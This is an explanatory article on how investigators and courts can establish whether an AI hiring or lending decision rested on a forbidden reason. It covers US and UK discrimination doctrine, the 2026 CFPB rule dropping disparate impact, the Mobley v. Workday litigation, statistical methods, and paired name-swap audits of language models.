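# How to verify that an AI decision rested on permissible reasons

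## What the law asks about the reasons for a decision

Anti-discrimination law forbids employers, lenders, landlords and some others to base certain decisions on protected characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability. Companies increasingly leave these decisions to AI models. Some are scoring formulas fitted to past repayment records, and others are language models that read a CV or loan file and write an assessment. When an applicant complains of being refused for a forbidden reason, someone has to find out the actual reason, even though there may be no manager to question.

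To find evidence of the reasons for an AI decision, investigators can study the record of outcomes, submit the same file twice with one attribute changed, divide a model's score among its inputs, read the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, or examine the network's internal states. How useful this evidence is depends on what the law requires someone to prove, and the law has more than one test.

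### Treatment and impact

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, while disparate impact means harm to a protected group from a neutral rule that lacks sufficient justification. The corresponding terms in the UK and the EU are direct and indirect discrimination.

The classic hiring case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), involved both kinds of discrimination at a power station in North Carolina. Until 1965 the Duke Power Company openly practised disparate treatment by keeping its Black workers in the labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job anywhere else in the plant. When the Civil Rights Act took effect, the company dropped that policy and used a high-school diploma and two general aptitude tests to decide who could have the better jobs. According to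 the 1960 census, 34 per cent of white men in the state had finished high school, against 12 per cent of Black men. The lower courts found no intention to discriminate in the new requirements, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because it had not shown that the diploma or the tests were related to performing the jobs well.

Car dealers who arrange loans commonly add their own markup to the bank's interest rate. In a case that settled in 2022, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, charged the dealer Passport Automotive with making Black and Latino customers pay higher financing costs and fees. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact as a Basis for Section 5 Claims* describes the case. Higher average charges like these could have two different causes. Salespeople may have added a percentage point when the customer was Black,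 which is disparate treatment. Or the dealer may have let its staff set markups as they pleased, for no racial reason that anyone can identify, and Black and Latino buyers ended up paying more. A challenge to that policy would be a claim of disparate impact.

In a disparate impact claim, a court asks whether the practice falls more heavily on a protected group, whether the business needs it, and whether a less harmful practice would work as well. The claim does not depend on anyone's reasons. Disparate treatment claims concern why the decision came out as it did, so the tests for a forbidden reason apply to them.

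### Causes, motives and false explanations

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on discrimination at work, forbids an employer to act against a person "because of" race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court read those words as a test of but-for cause, meaning a factor without which the decision would have been different. A court applies this test by changing one fact, keeping the others the same and asking whether the outcome changes. Gerald Bostock lost a county job in Georgia soon after joining a gay softball league. The Court imagined two employees, a man and a woman, who are both attracted to men and are otherwise alike. If the employer fires only the man for that attraction, his sex is a but-for cause, because the employer accepts the same attraction in the woman.

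A decision can have many but-for causes at once. The Court gave the example of a collision in which one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn. The crash would not have happened without both mistakes. An employer therefore cannot avoid liability by pointing to a second, lawful reason that was also necessary for the decision. Avoiding knowledge of an applicant's specific traits is no defense either. The Court described an application form with a single box for anyone who is Black or Catholic. An employer that rejects everyone who ticks the box breaks the law, even if it never learns which of the two any applicant is.

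The but-for test can miss discrimination when a decision had more than one sufficient reason. If a firm rejects a candidate both for a missing licence and for her race, and either would have been enough, removing her race would not change the outcome, so the test does not identify race as a cause. Congress addressed this problem for employment in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. A worker can now establish a violation by showing that a protected characteristic was a motivating factor, meaning that it played a part in the decision, even if the outcome would have been the same without it. But if the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, a court can declare the violation, order the employer to stop and award lawyers' fees, but cannot award damages or order the employer to hire, promote or reinstate anyone.

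Suppose a hiring model takes ten points off the score of every woman, and the employer interviews everyone who scores 60 or above. A woman who would have scored 65 gets 55 and no interview, so her sex is a but-for cause of that result. A woman who would have scored 40 gets 30, but she would not have been interviewed anyway. Under the text of the 1991 Act, she still has a claim, though she could win at most a court order and her lawyers' fees. An auditor who checks only whether removing the deduction changes the decision would miss her case.

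The motivating-factor rule does not apply to every statute. The Supreme Court has refused to extend it to age discrimination at work (*Gross v. FBL Financial Services*, 2009) or to race claims under section 1981, the Reconstruction-era statute on contracts (*Comcast*, 2020). Both kinds of claim require but-for cause. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the federal lending statute, has no counterpart to the 1991 clause, and the Supreme Court has not decided what causal test its phrase "on the basis of" requires.

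Plaintiffs rarely have direct proof of a reason, so courts also let them prove it indirectly. The aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas laid off Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, who then joined a protest in which drivers blocked the roads to the plant. When the company later advertised for mechanics, Green applied, and it rejected him, citing the protest. *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973) set out a sequence for such cases. Green first had to show that he belonged to a racial minority, had applied and was qualified, and that after rejecting him the company kept looking for people with his qualifications. The company then had to give a lawful reason. Green could answer that the reason was a pretext, for instance by showing that the company had kept or rehired white workers who did comparable things.

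If the explanation turns out to be false, a jury may infer that the true reason was the forbidden one (*Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing*, 2000). It is not required to, because people also lie for other reasons (*St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks*, 1993). The inference relies on the common-sense assumption that people who hide a reason probably have one worth hiding. It is far from clear that this applies to language models, which may give a wrong explanation without hiding anything.

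### The UK test, and protection in both directions

British law goes further than American law in disregarding motive. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a married couple, both aged 61, went to the council's swimming pool. The council gave free entry to anyone who had reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so Mrs James got in free and Mr James paid 75 pence. The House of Lords held by three to two that the council had discriminated directly against Mr James, because he would have got in free but for his sex. The council had wanted to help people living on pensions, but that was no defence, and neither was the fact that its rule mentioned pension age and not sex.

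The Equality Act 2010 defines direct discrimination as less favourable treatment "because of" a protected characteristic. A defendant can justify it only when the characteristic is age. In the *JFS* case of 2009, about a Jewish school's admissions policy, the Supreme Court said that if the criterion is itself discriminatory, as pension age was, the inquiry ends there. If it is not, the court must ask what went on in the decision-maker's head, consciously or otherwise. Under *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* (1999), the characteristic need only have been a significant influence, not the sole or main one, and a person can discriminate without realising it.

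These protections cover majorities as well as minorities. Ohio's youth-corrections agency passed over Marlean Ames, a heterosexual employee, for a promotion in favour of a lesbian colleague, then demoted her and gave her old post to a gay man. The lower courts dismissed her claim because, as a member of a majority group, she also had to show "background circumstances" suggesting that her employer was unusual in discriminating against the majority, and she had not. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this extra requirement because Title VII protects "any individual" and sets the same standard for everyone. A company that notices its model approving too few Black applicants therefore cannot simply give Black applicants extra points, because that would itself be a decision based on race.

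### Whether a model can have intent

American courts routinely describe disparate treatment as *intentional* discrimination, a description that is hard to apply to AI models. On one view, intent is a state of mind and a model is a formula that turns a file into an output, so only the developer who built the model or the deployer who uses it to make decisions can have intent. Supporters of this view usually cite *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about Massachusetts's preference for veterans in civil-service jobs. The legislature knew that nearly all veterans were men, but the Court upheld the preference because the legislature had acted in spite of the effect on women, not because of it. By the same reasoning, a bank that trains a model to predict defaults, and does not want it to treat women worse, has not intentionally discriminated against women even if the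 model does treat them worse.

The other view is that using the characteristic is enough to make the discrimination intentional. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the department charged female employees about 15 per cent more than men for the same pension because women live longer. The actuarial tables were right and nobody bore women any ill will, but the Court still found disparate treatment because the department had set each woman's contribution by her sex. In *Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker had barred fertile women from work with lead to protect unborn children. The Court added that the absence of a malevolent motive does not make an openly sex-based policy neutral. Under these cases, "intentional" means little more than that the company deliberately applied a criterion that included the characteristic. A company that runs a model with race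 among its inputs meets that description, whatever its staff feel about race.

Where somebody wrote the characteristic into the criterion, the second view seems clearly right. *Feeney* doesn't conflict with it, because the Massachusetts statute used military service as its criterion, not sex. The main disagreement is about criteria that nobody wrote. A language model screening CVs might infer an applicant's sex from a first name or a netball captaincy and mark her down for it, though no engineer asked for this and no manager knows about it. Those who think use is enough can point out that an employer is responsible for a recruiter who does the same thing, whether or not head office knows. Those who insist on human intent can reply that the model, unlike the recruiter, has no mind, and that disparate impact law already covers harm without intent.

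The two views differ somewhat less when a company knows what its model responds to. *Feeney* protects a decision-maker who merely foresees an unequal result. A company that learns its model responds to sex and keeps using it knows the criterion itself, so it would be hard for the company to maintain that the treatment was unintentional. Both views require evidence of what the model responds to, and the stricter one also requires evidence of what people knew and wanted.

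### The 2026 credit rule

Federal credit regulation has recently moved towards the stricter view. ECOA forbids lenders to discriminate on the basis of race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance or has exercised certain consumer rights. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) fills in the details through Regulation B, which had recognised disparate impact since 1977 as the "effects test". The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April and effective from 21 July, removed the effects test and states that the test does not apply under the Act.

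The CFPB bases its argument on the wording of the statute. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Court looked for statutory wording about the consequences of an action as well as the mindset of the actor. The Fair Housing Act forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a dwelling, and the age-discrimination statute covers acts that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker. The CFPB found no similar wording in ECOA. It also worried that lenders afraid of disparate-impact claims will start balancing outcomes by race, which it said raises constitutional problems.

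About 64,500 comments came in, most of them hostile. Opponents replied that *Griggs* had used the words "on the basis of", that Congress borrowed them a few years later, and that a 1976 Senate report said courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a creditor's practices. They could also cite *Inclusive Communities*, which extended disparate impact to a second section of the housing statute, on home loans and similar transactions. That section bans discrimination "because of" race and has no wording about effects either. The Bureau answers that the section sits next to an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless unless disparate-impact liability existed, whereas ECOA's exemptions excuse only what would otherwise be disparate treatment. The argument is reasonable, but it relies heavily on one exemption. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections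 in Regulation B*, the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, finds it incredible that fifty years of agencies and courts, under both parties, had misread the statute. The Bureau counts only two federal appeals courts that found disparate impact in ECOA, neither with much attention to the text, and one of those judgments was later vacated on other grounds.

Several commenters argued that intent is hard to prove against a loan officer and may be impossible to prove against an automated credit model, so disparate impact is the claim that matters. The CFPB replied that disparate-impact liability may burden AI developers and users, and so hold back models that could widen access to credit. It added that, in any case, the decision belonged to Congress, which had already made it.

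The Bureau's official commentary still treats some uses of a proxy, a facially neutral criterion that stands in for a protected characteristic, as disparate treatment. The proxy must have been "designed or applied" "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" on that ground. The commentary's passage on credit-scoring systems doesn't require intent for use of the characteristic itself: "Besides age, no other prohibited basis may be used as a variable." A lender whose model takes sex as an input is therefore in breach whatever the lender intended. If the model learned a proxy for sex without anyone's help, the lender is probably not in breach, as far as the commentary goes.

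The new rule makes proof of reasons much more important. Under the old rule, a rejected borrower who could show a large and unjustified disparity did not need to know why the model produced it, but now the case depends entirely on the reason. Commenters from the lending industry asked the Bureau to confirm that statistical imbalances alone cannot establish disparate treatment, and others asked whether lenders may keep estimating applicants' race and sex to check their own results. The Bureau declined to settle either point in the regulation and left the sufficiency of evidence to the courts.

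The National Fair Housing Alliance sued over the rule in Washington in May 2026. According to NCLC's summary, the complaint alleges that the rule conflicts with the statute, that the Bureau mishandled the cost-benefit analysis and the required consultation of small businesses, and that the acting director had no authority to act as director. The plaintiff did not ask for an interim order, so the rule took effect on schedule. On 29 October the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed another suit in federal court in Massachusetts, according to their lawyers' press release, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Law360 also covered that suit in *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Both cases still appear to be pending. Even if the rule stands, it does not bind judges on what ECOA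 means. Courts have decided such questions for themselves since *Loper Bright* (2024), so a borrower can still ask a court to reject the Bureau's reading.

### What survives elsewhere

Other federal agencies have moved the same way. Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* reports that the FTC announced on 7 August 2026 that it would bring no more disparate-impact claims. The FTC said it will still pursue disparate treatment under ECOA, and a footnote in the policy statement disclaims any effect on other federal, state or local laws. Berry (2026) writes in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the announcement brought the agency into line with the rest of the government.

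Congress wrote disparate impact liability for employers into Title VII in 1991. Federal agencies can stop enforcing that provision but cannot repeal it, so a rejected job applicant can still sue over a screening model that shuts out a protected group without a business need.

Housing is in between. The Supreme Court's 2015 decision still stands, and NCLC points out that it covers mortgages, home-equity loans and home-improvement loans. HUD's regulation is less secure. In January, the department opened a proceeding on its disparate-impact rules (HUD, 2026), which Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* describes as a plan to rescind them. Rescinding them would, by the same account, leave the protection in place but make it harder to enforce, because courts would have to work out the details without a regulation.

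The law that remains for car loans, credit cards and personal loans is mostly state law. By NCLC's count, every state except Mississippi has a statute on credit discrimination, though not all of these statutes cover disparate impact. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that the state's statute may cover it. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 affirming that they will continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections, including in lending and employment.

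New Jersey has gone furthest, adopting a full disparate-impact regulation in December 2025 that covers employment, housing and home lending and includes provisions on automated decision tools. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on 3 September 2026. As Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, the association argues that lenders can be sure of complying only by making race-conscious choices, but federal law forbids them to consider race in a credit decision. No judge had ruled when Romero wrote. The complaint overstates the conflict, since a lender can often drop or replace a criterion without looking at any individual's race. But the conflict is real for a lender that wants to correct a model by giving it the protected characteristic as an input, as *Ames* makes clear.

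In late 2026, a national lender may have to defend the same model under several legal tests at once. For a mortgage, both the model's effects and the reasons for its decisions matter. For a car loan, federal regulators look only at the reasons, while regulators in some states may also look at the effects. The CFPB did not change the lender's duty to tell refused applicants why they were refused.

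### Two models that decide alike

An invented example shows that much can depend on reasons that the decisions do not reveal. A lender knows three facts about each applicant, each recorded as 0 or 1. Income, *I*, is 1 if the applicant earns enough to repay. Group, *G*, is 1 if the applicant belongs to a particular protected group. Neighbourhood, *Z*, is 1 if the applicant lives in a particular part of town. Income and group are independent, and half the applicants have *I* = 1 and half have *G* = 1. The town is completely segregated, so *Z* always equals *G* among real applicants.

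Model A approves an applicant if *I* = 1 and *Z* = 0, where *Z* is neighbourhood. Model B uses group, *G*, instead of neighbourhood, and approves an applicant if *I* = 1 and *G* = 0.

| Income *I* | Group *G* | Neighbourhood *Z* | Share of real applicants | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | one quarter | refuses | refuses |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | one quarter | refuses | refuses |
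| 1 | 0 | 0 | one quarter | approves | approves |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | one quarter | refuses | refuses |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | none | refuses | approves |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | none | approves | refuses |

The models differ only in the last two rows, which match no one in the town, so they make the same decision on every real file. (Two further combinations with *I* = 0 also match no one, and both models would refuse them.) Each model approves half of the applicants with *G* = 0 and none of those with *G* = 1.

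The law treats the two models differently. Model B uses a protected characteristic as a variable, which Regulation B forbids outright. Model A uses an address, and under the 2026 rule that is disparate treatment only if someone designed or applied the criterion in order to disadvantage the group. If the loan is a mortgage, the lender may also have to justify the effect.

Both models refuse the applicant with *I* = *G* = *Z* = 1, who earns enough to repay. Changing only the group in that file leads model B to approve, while model A still refuses. Changing only the neighbourhood leads model A, but not model B, to approve.

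## Outcome records from systems in use

People who suspect a model of discrimination can rarely test it on altered applications, but they may be able to get a list of its past decisions with some facts about each applicant. American courts have long accepted such records as evidence of disparate impact and sometimes of intent.

### Comparing selection rates

The simplest calculation compares how often two groups succeed. In 1978 four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, adopted the four-fifths rule for hiring tests. Under this rule of thumb, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80 per cent of the most successful group's rate.

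Suppose a screening model reads applications for an electrician's job from 200 men and 200 women. It passes 100 of the men (50 per cent) and 70 of the women (35 per cent) to a recruiter. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 35/50, or 0.70, so the model fails the four-fifths rule, which requires at least 0.80.

The ratio does not depend on the number of applicants. If the model had passed 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women, the ratio would be the same, but luck could easily explain the gap. Statisticians therefore also measure the gap in standard deviations, a unit for the typical size of chance variation. Chance alone produces a gap of two or more standard deviations about one time in twenty. The gap is about three standard deviations with 400 applicants and less than one with 40. In large AI systems, a gap that chance did not cause may still be too small to matter. A model that passes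 50 per cent of a million men and 49 per cent of a million women easily satisfies the four-fifths rule, yet the gap is about fourteen standard deviations.

### Controlling for qualifications

A gap that isn't due to chance may still have an innocent cause. Suppose the electrician's job calls for a licence, and more of the men have one:

| | Men passed | Women passed |
|---|---|---|
| With licence | 96 of 160 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
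| Without licence | 4 of 40 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| All | 100 of 200 (50%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |

Men and women with the same licence status do equally well. The 15-point gap appears only when the analyst leaves the licence out.

Regression makes the same comparison with many qualifications at once. The analyst fits an equation such as

chance of passing = *a* + *b* × (female) + *c* × (licence),

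where "female" and "licence" are each 1 or 0. The coefficient *b* is the average difference between women and men with the same licence status. Without the licence term, *b* is −0.15. With it, *b* is 0 and *c* is 0.50. Employers often argue that the plaintiff's regression omitted something that mattered. In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), the Supreme Court said that leaving out a variable normally affects how much weight a regression deserves, not whether a court may consider it.

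Adding variables can also hide discrimination. Suppose the numbers in the table stay the same, but "with licence" is replaced by "rated a strong match" by an earlier piece of software. The men and women are equally skilled, but the software gave the rating to 160 men and only 100 women because it marks women down. The regression again gives *b* = 0, and the analyst correctly reports that the process treats equally rated men and women alike, but the discrimination happened in the rating. Lawyers and economists call such a rating a tainted variable.

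A healthcare algorithm provides a real example of a tainted variable. Polek and Sandy, in *The Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, describe a 2019 study in which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a model that used predicted medical costs to measure how much care patients needed. Hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. The researchers found the problem by comparing patients who were equally sick, and an analyst who compared patients with the same predicted cost would have missed it.

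The licence and the rating produce identical tables, so no statistical test can show which one to control for. The analyst needs to know how each variable came about and whether the job requires it.

### When nobody recorded race

All these calculations require data on who belongs to which group. Employers often ask applicants for their race and sex on a voluntary form, but Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask about race, with exceptions such as home mortgages. Analysts therefore estimate race. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census figures on surnames with the racial make-up of the applicant's neighbourhood. The CFPB used it to examine car lenders in the 2010s.

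Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white. The applicant lives in a district that is home to 4 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. The method multiplies the two figures for each race, giving 0.5 × 4 = 2 for Black and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for white. The estimated probability that the applicant is Black is 2/(2 + 0.5), or 80 per cent. The analyst then either counts the applicant as 0.8 of a Black person and 0.2 of a white person, or assigns the applicant to the more likely race.

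The errors this causes depend on the lender's actual reasons. A hypothetical lender has 100 applicants in an eastern district, 80 Black and 20 white, and 100 in a western district, 20 Black and 80 white. For simplicity, the analyst uses only addresses.

| What the lender's model responds to | True gap in approval rates | Estimate using probabilities | Estimate using most likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
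| District only: approves 50% in the east, 80% in the west | 18 points | 18 points | 30 points |
| Race only: approves 40% of Black and 60% of white applicants | 20 points | 7 points | 12 points |

A model that responds only to race approves 44 per cent of applicants in the east and 56 per cent in the west. The analyst sees those two averages but not the differences in approval between neighbours of different races, where most of the discrimination occurs. Adding surnames helps, though people who share both a surname and a district can still differ in race. The method therefore tends to understate a gap when the model uses race itself, which is the clearest kind of disparate treatment.

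### From disparity to intent

Two employment cases from 1977 are the usual starting point for deciding how far statistics can prove a forbidden reason.

In *Teamsters v. United States*, the government accused a national trucking company of keeping Black and Hispanic workers out of its long-distance driving jobs. In 1971, 8 of the company's 1,828 long-distance drivers were Black and 5 had Spanish surnames. Government witnesses also described more than forty instances of discrimination. The Supreme Court reasoned that fair hiring normally produces, over time, a workforce that roughly resembles the surrounding population, so an unexplained, near-total absence of minority drivers is evidence that discrimination was the company's regular practice.

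*Hazelwood School District v. United States* concerned teacher hiring in a suburb of St. Louis. The Court said that gross statistical disparities alone may, in a proper case, establish an initial case of intentional discrimination, which the employer then has to answer. But the result depended on which teachers the district could have hired. Over two years it had hired 405 teachers, 15 of them Black. In the city and county together, 15.4 per cent of teachers were Black. At that rate, the district would have hired about 62 Black teachers, more than six standard deviations above the actual number. Without the city, whose own schools were trying to recruit a half-Black staff, the figure was 5.7 per cent, or about 23 Black hires, which is less than two standard deviations above the actual number. The Court sent the case back for the lower court to decide which area was the right comparison.

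A screening system's log removes some of this uncertainty because it records who actually applied. But it is harder to infer intent from a disparity when a model does the screening. In *Teamsters*, people at each depot had chosen the drivers, so the Court could infer their intent. A model can learn from past data to disadvantage a group without anyone choosing that result. A gross disparity is therefore good evidence that the model responds to something associated with the group, but much weaker evidence that the company wanted it to.

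Statistics about a pattern are also weak evidence of the reason for any one decision. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man on death row in Georgia relied on a study that controlled for 39 non-racial variables. It found that people charged with killing white victims were 4.3 times as likely to be sentenced to death as those charged with killing Black victims. The Court assumed that the study was valid but held that it did not prove a discriminatory purpose in his case. His claim was constitutional, and the Court accepts statistics more readily under Title VII. But a rejected applicant who wants to know why they were refused faces a similar gap in the evidence.

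### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading American case on AI hiring concerns Workday, a Californian company whose software many large employers use to receive and sort applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its customers since 2017 and been rejected every time. According to HR Dive, he inferred that software had made the decisions because many rejections arrived immediately or in the middle of the night. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports the plaintiffs' claim that his CV could have indicated his race because it listed Morehouse College, a historically Black college.

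The court dismissed the original complaint but let Mobley amend it. The EEOC then filed a brief supporting him. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the agency argued that an AI vendor could be directly liable for discrimination that its product causes. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday had intended to discriminate but allowed the disparate impact claims to continue. She also held that Workday was not an employment agency. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that, under her ruling, Workday could still be the employers' agent if they had delegated the work of rejecting and advancing candidates to it.

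In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over so they could join the age claim. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes a feature called Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from a job posting and an application and rates the match for the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday objected that many of the applicants had not been qualified for the jobs. Lin replied that applicants must show they were qualified to make an initial case of disparate treatment, but not of disparate impact. She also distinguished Workday's own recommendations from criteria that an employer chooses. If the software merely applied an employer's age cutoff, Workday would be no more liable than the maker of a spreadsheet. According to the legal blog Labor and Employment Law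 Insights, Workday had told the court that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system in the relevant period.

In early 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age-discrimination statute does not protect job applicants, HR Dive reports. Maatman, Brown and Underwood summarise her next major ruling, on 22 June, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. That ruling let two further sets of claims proceed. The plaintiffs can sue under California's employment discrimination statute, wherever they live, because they allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer, can also pursue her claim that such tools detect signs of illness, including medical leave or patterns consistent with treatment and recovery. Lin decided that Hughes had permission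 to add these allegations but did not rule on whether they were true. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants and a theory that Workday was liable as an employer for using the tools in its own hiring, because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add either.

Workday denies all the claims and says that its customers control their own hiring. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) quotes the company's statement after the June ruling: "Our technology looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". The plaintiffs do not have to disprove this, because the surviving claims are about effects. But there are ways to test this statement about the model's reasons.

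### Testing Workday's statement

The statement could mean that the software receives no field for race, age or disability. A complete list of the inputs would settle that. It could also mean that a candidate's score does not depend on those traits even indirectly. That is much harder to establish, because a CV can indicate age through a graduation year, race through a historically Black college, and disability through a gap for medical treatment.

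The most useful records would be the match scores, joined to each applicant's age, race and disability and to a measure of qualifications that did not come from Workday. Controlling for the skills that Candidate Skills Match extracted could hide discrimination, because the extraction may itself be biased. Records from employers that switched the feature on partway through the period would also help. If the share of over-40s reaching an interview fell after the switch at those employers but not at others, the software would be the likely cause. But the records would not show what in the CVs lowered the scores. To find that out, someone would have to resubmit the same CV with the graduation year or the medical leave removed.

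Little of this evidence is available so far. Workday says it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups, but in May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the test data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, report that she also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, but ordered it to produce demographic filings about its own workforce, since Workday uses the same tools itself. The plaintiffs were also slow to gather evidence. In January, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in its *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that their lawyers had not subpoenaed any third party three months after receiving a list of Workday's customers.

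The plaintiffs asked for class certification on 14 September 2026, and Workday opposed it on 10 November. Workday also asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation and did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. In 2025 Lin had expected that graduation years could often stand in for age. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

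Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcome, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weak because rejection is common. The plaintiffs' figures for 2024 are about 356 million applications and 27 million offers, or roughly one offer for every thirteen applications. At that rate, most applicants would report mostly rejections from both sets of employers, whether or not the software discriminates.

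Mobley's own record is weak evidence for a similar reason. If each of 100 applications had an independent one-in-thirteen chance of success, about one applicant in 3,000 would be rejected every time, which is many people among millions of applicants. Someone who applies for unsuitable jobs will be rejected far more often. The rejections that arrived at night suggest automation, but an automated rejection can have a lawful reason.

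### The lender's records

Even complete records may not identify the reason. The lender in the segregated town approves everyone in one group who earns enough to repay and nobody in the other. Income cannot explain that, so a regulator would have good grounds to investigate. But group *G* and neighbourhood *Z* are equal in every real file, so each of the following formulas fits the records perfectly:

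approval = *I* × (1 − *wG* − (1 − *w*)*Z*), for any *w* from 0 to 1.

With *w* = 0 the formula is model A, which uses neighbourhood, and with *w* = 1 it is model B, which uses group. More applicants from the same town would not help determine *w*, because they would fit every value equally well.

In a less segregated town, a few applicants would live outside their group's usual neighbourhood, and the decisions on their files would distinguish the two models. The analyst would need to know their actual group, since an estimate based on address would substitute *Z* for *G*. It is harder to tell what a language model reading a whole CV relied on, because names, colleges, hobbies and career gaps tend to occur together, and few real applicants differ in only one of them. In the segregated town, no applicant lives outside their group's neighbourhood, so an investigator has to make up a file and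 run it to distinguish model A from model B.

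## Paired tests that change one attribute and compare decisions

In a paired test, an investigator submits the same invented file to a model twice, with one attribute changed, and compares the decisions. Economists used a similar method on employers before it was applied to models. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, to which they randomly assigned names common among either white or Black Americans. Employers called back about 6.5 per cent of the applicants with Black names and about 1.5 times that share of those with white names, according to Gao, Jiang and Yan's *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026).

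Résumé experiments compare averages over many employers because an employer might notice the same résumé arriving twice under different names. A language model normally has no record of earlier requests, so an investigator can show it both versions of a file and repeat the test thousands of times.

Gao and colleagues applied the method to fourteen models released between 2023 and 2026. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of candidates for each, identical except for the name. The model had to answer yes or no to whether a candidate should get a phone interview. Only pairs that received different answers contribute to a gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, chose only the candidate with the white name in 953 pairs and only the candidate with the Black name in 443. The net difference is 510 out of 24,024 pairs, or 2.1 percentage points, slightly more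 than the 1.6 points that a large field experiment found among human recruiters at 108 big companies.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could produce such a split. If the name made no difference, each disagreeing pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With *b* disagreements in one direction and *c* in the other, the test statistic is

(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*).

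Here it comes to about 186, and chance alone pushes it above 3.84 only one time in twenty.

Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. One of those four, GPT-5.4-mini, gave a yes to only the white-named candidate in 871 pairs and to only the Black-named candidate in 904. Its average gap is close to zero, but the two candidates got different answers in 7 per cent of pairs. A balanced average would not protect an employer if the names caused those differences. In *Bostock*, the Supreme Court said that an employer who fires women for being too masculine and men for being too feminine doubles its liability. However, some of the differences may arise because the model gives varying answers to the same question, and Gao and colleagues did not measure how often that happens.

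Comparing only decisions can also miss changes in the underlying scores. A woman whose sex lowered her score without changing the outcome may still have a motivating-factor claim, so an investigator who can see the scores should compare them too.

### How many pairs a test needs

Suppose an auditor expects the two decisions to differ in 10 per cent of pairs and wants to detect a net gap of 3 points. That means 6.5 per cent of pairs go against women and 3.5 per cent go against men. The auditor will accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap if it exists. With *d* for the share of pairs that disagree and *g* for the net gap, the standard approximation for the number of pairs is

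*n* = (1.96 × √*d* + 0.84 × √(*d* − *g*²))² / *g*².

Putting in *d* = 0.10 and *g* = 0.03 gives about 870 pairs.

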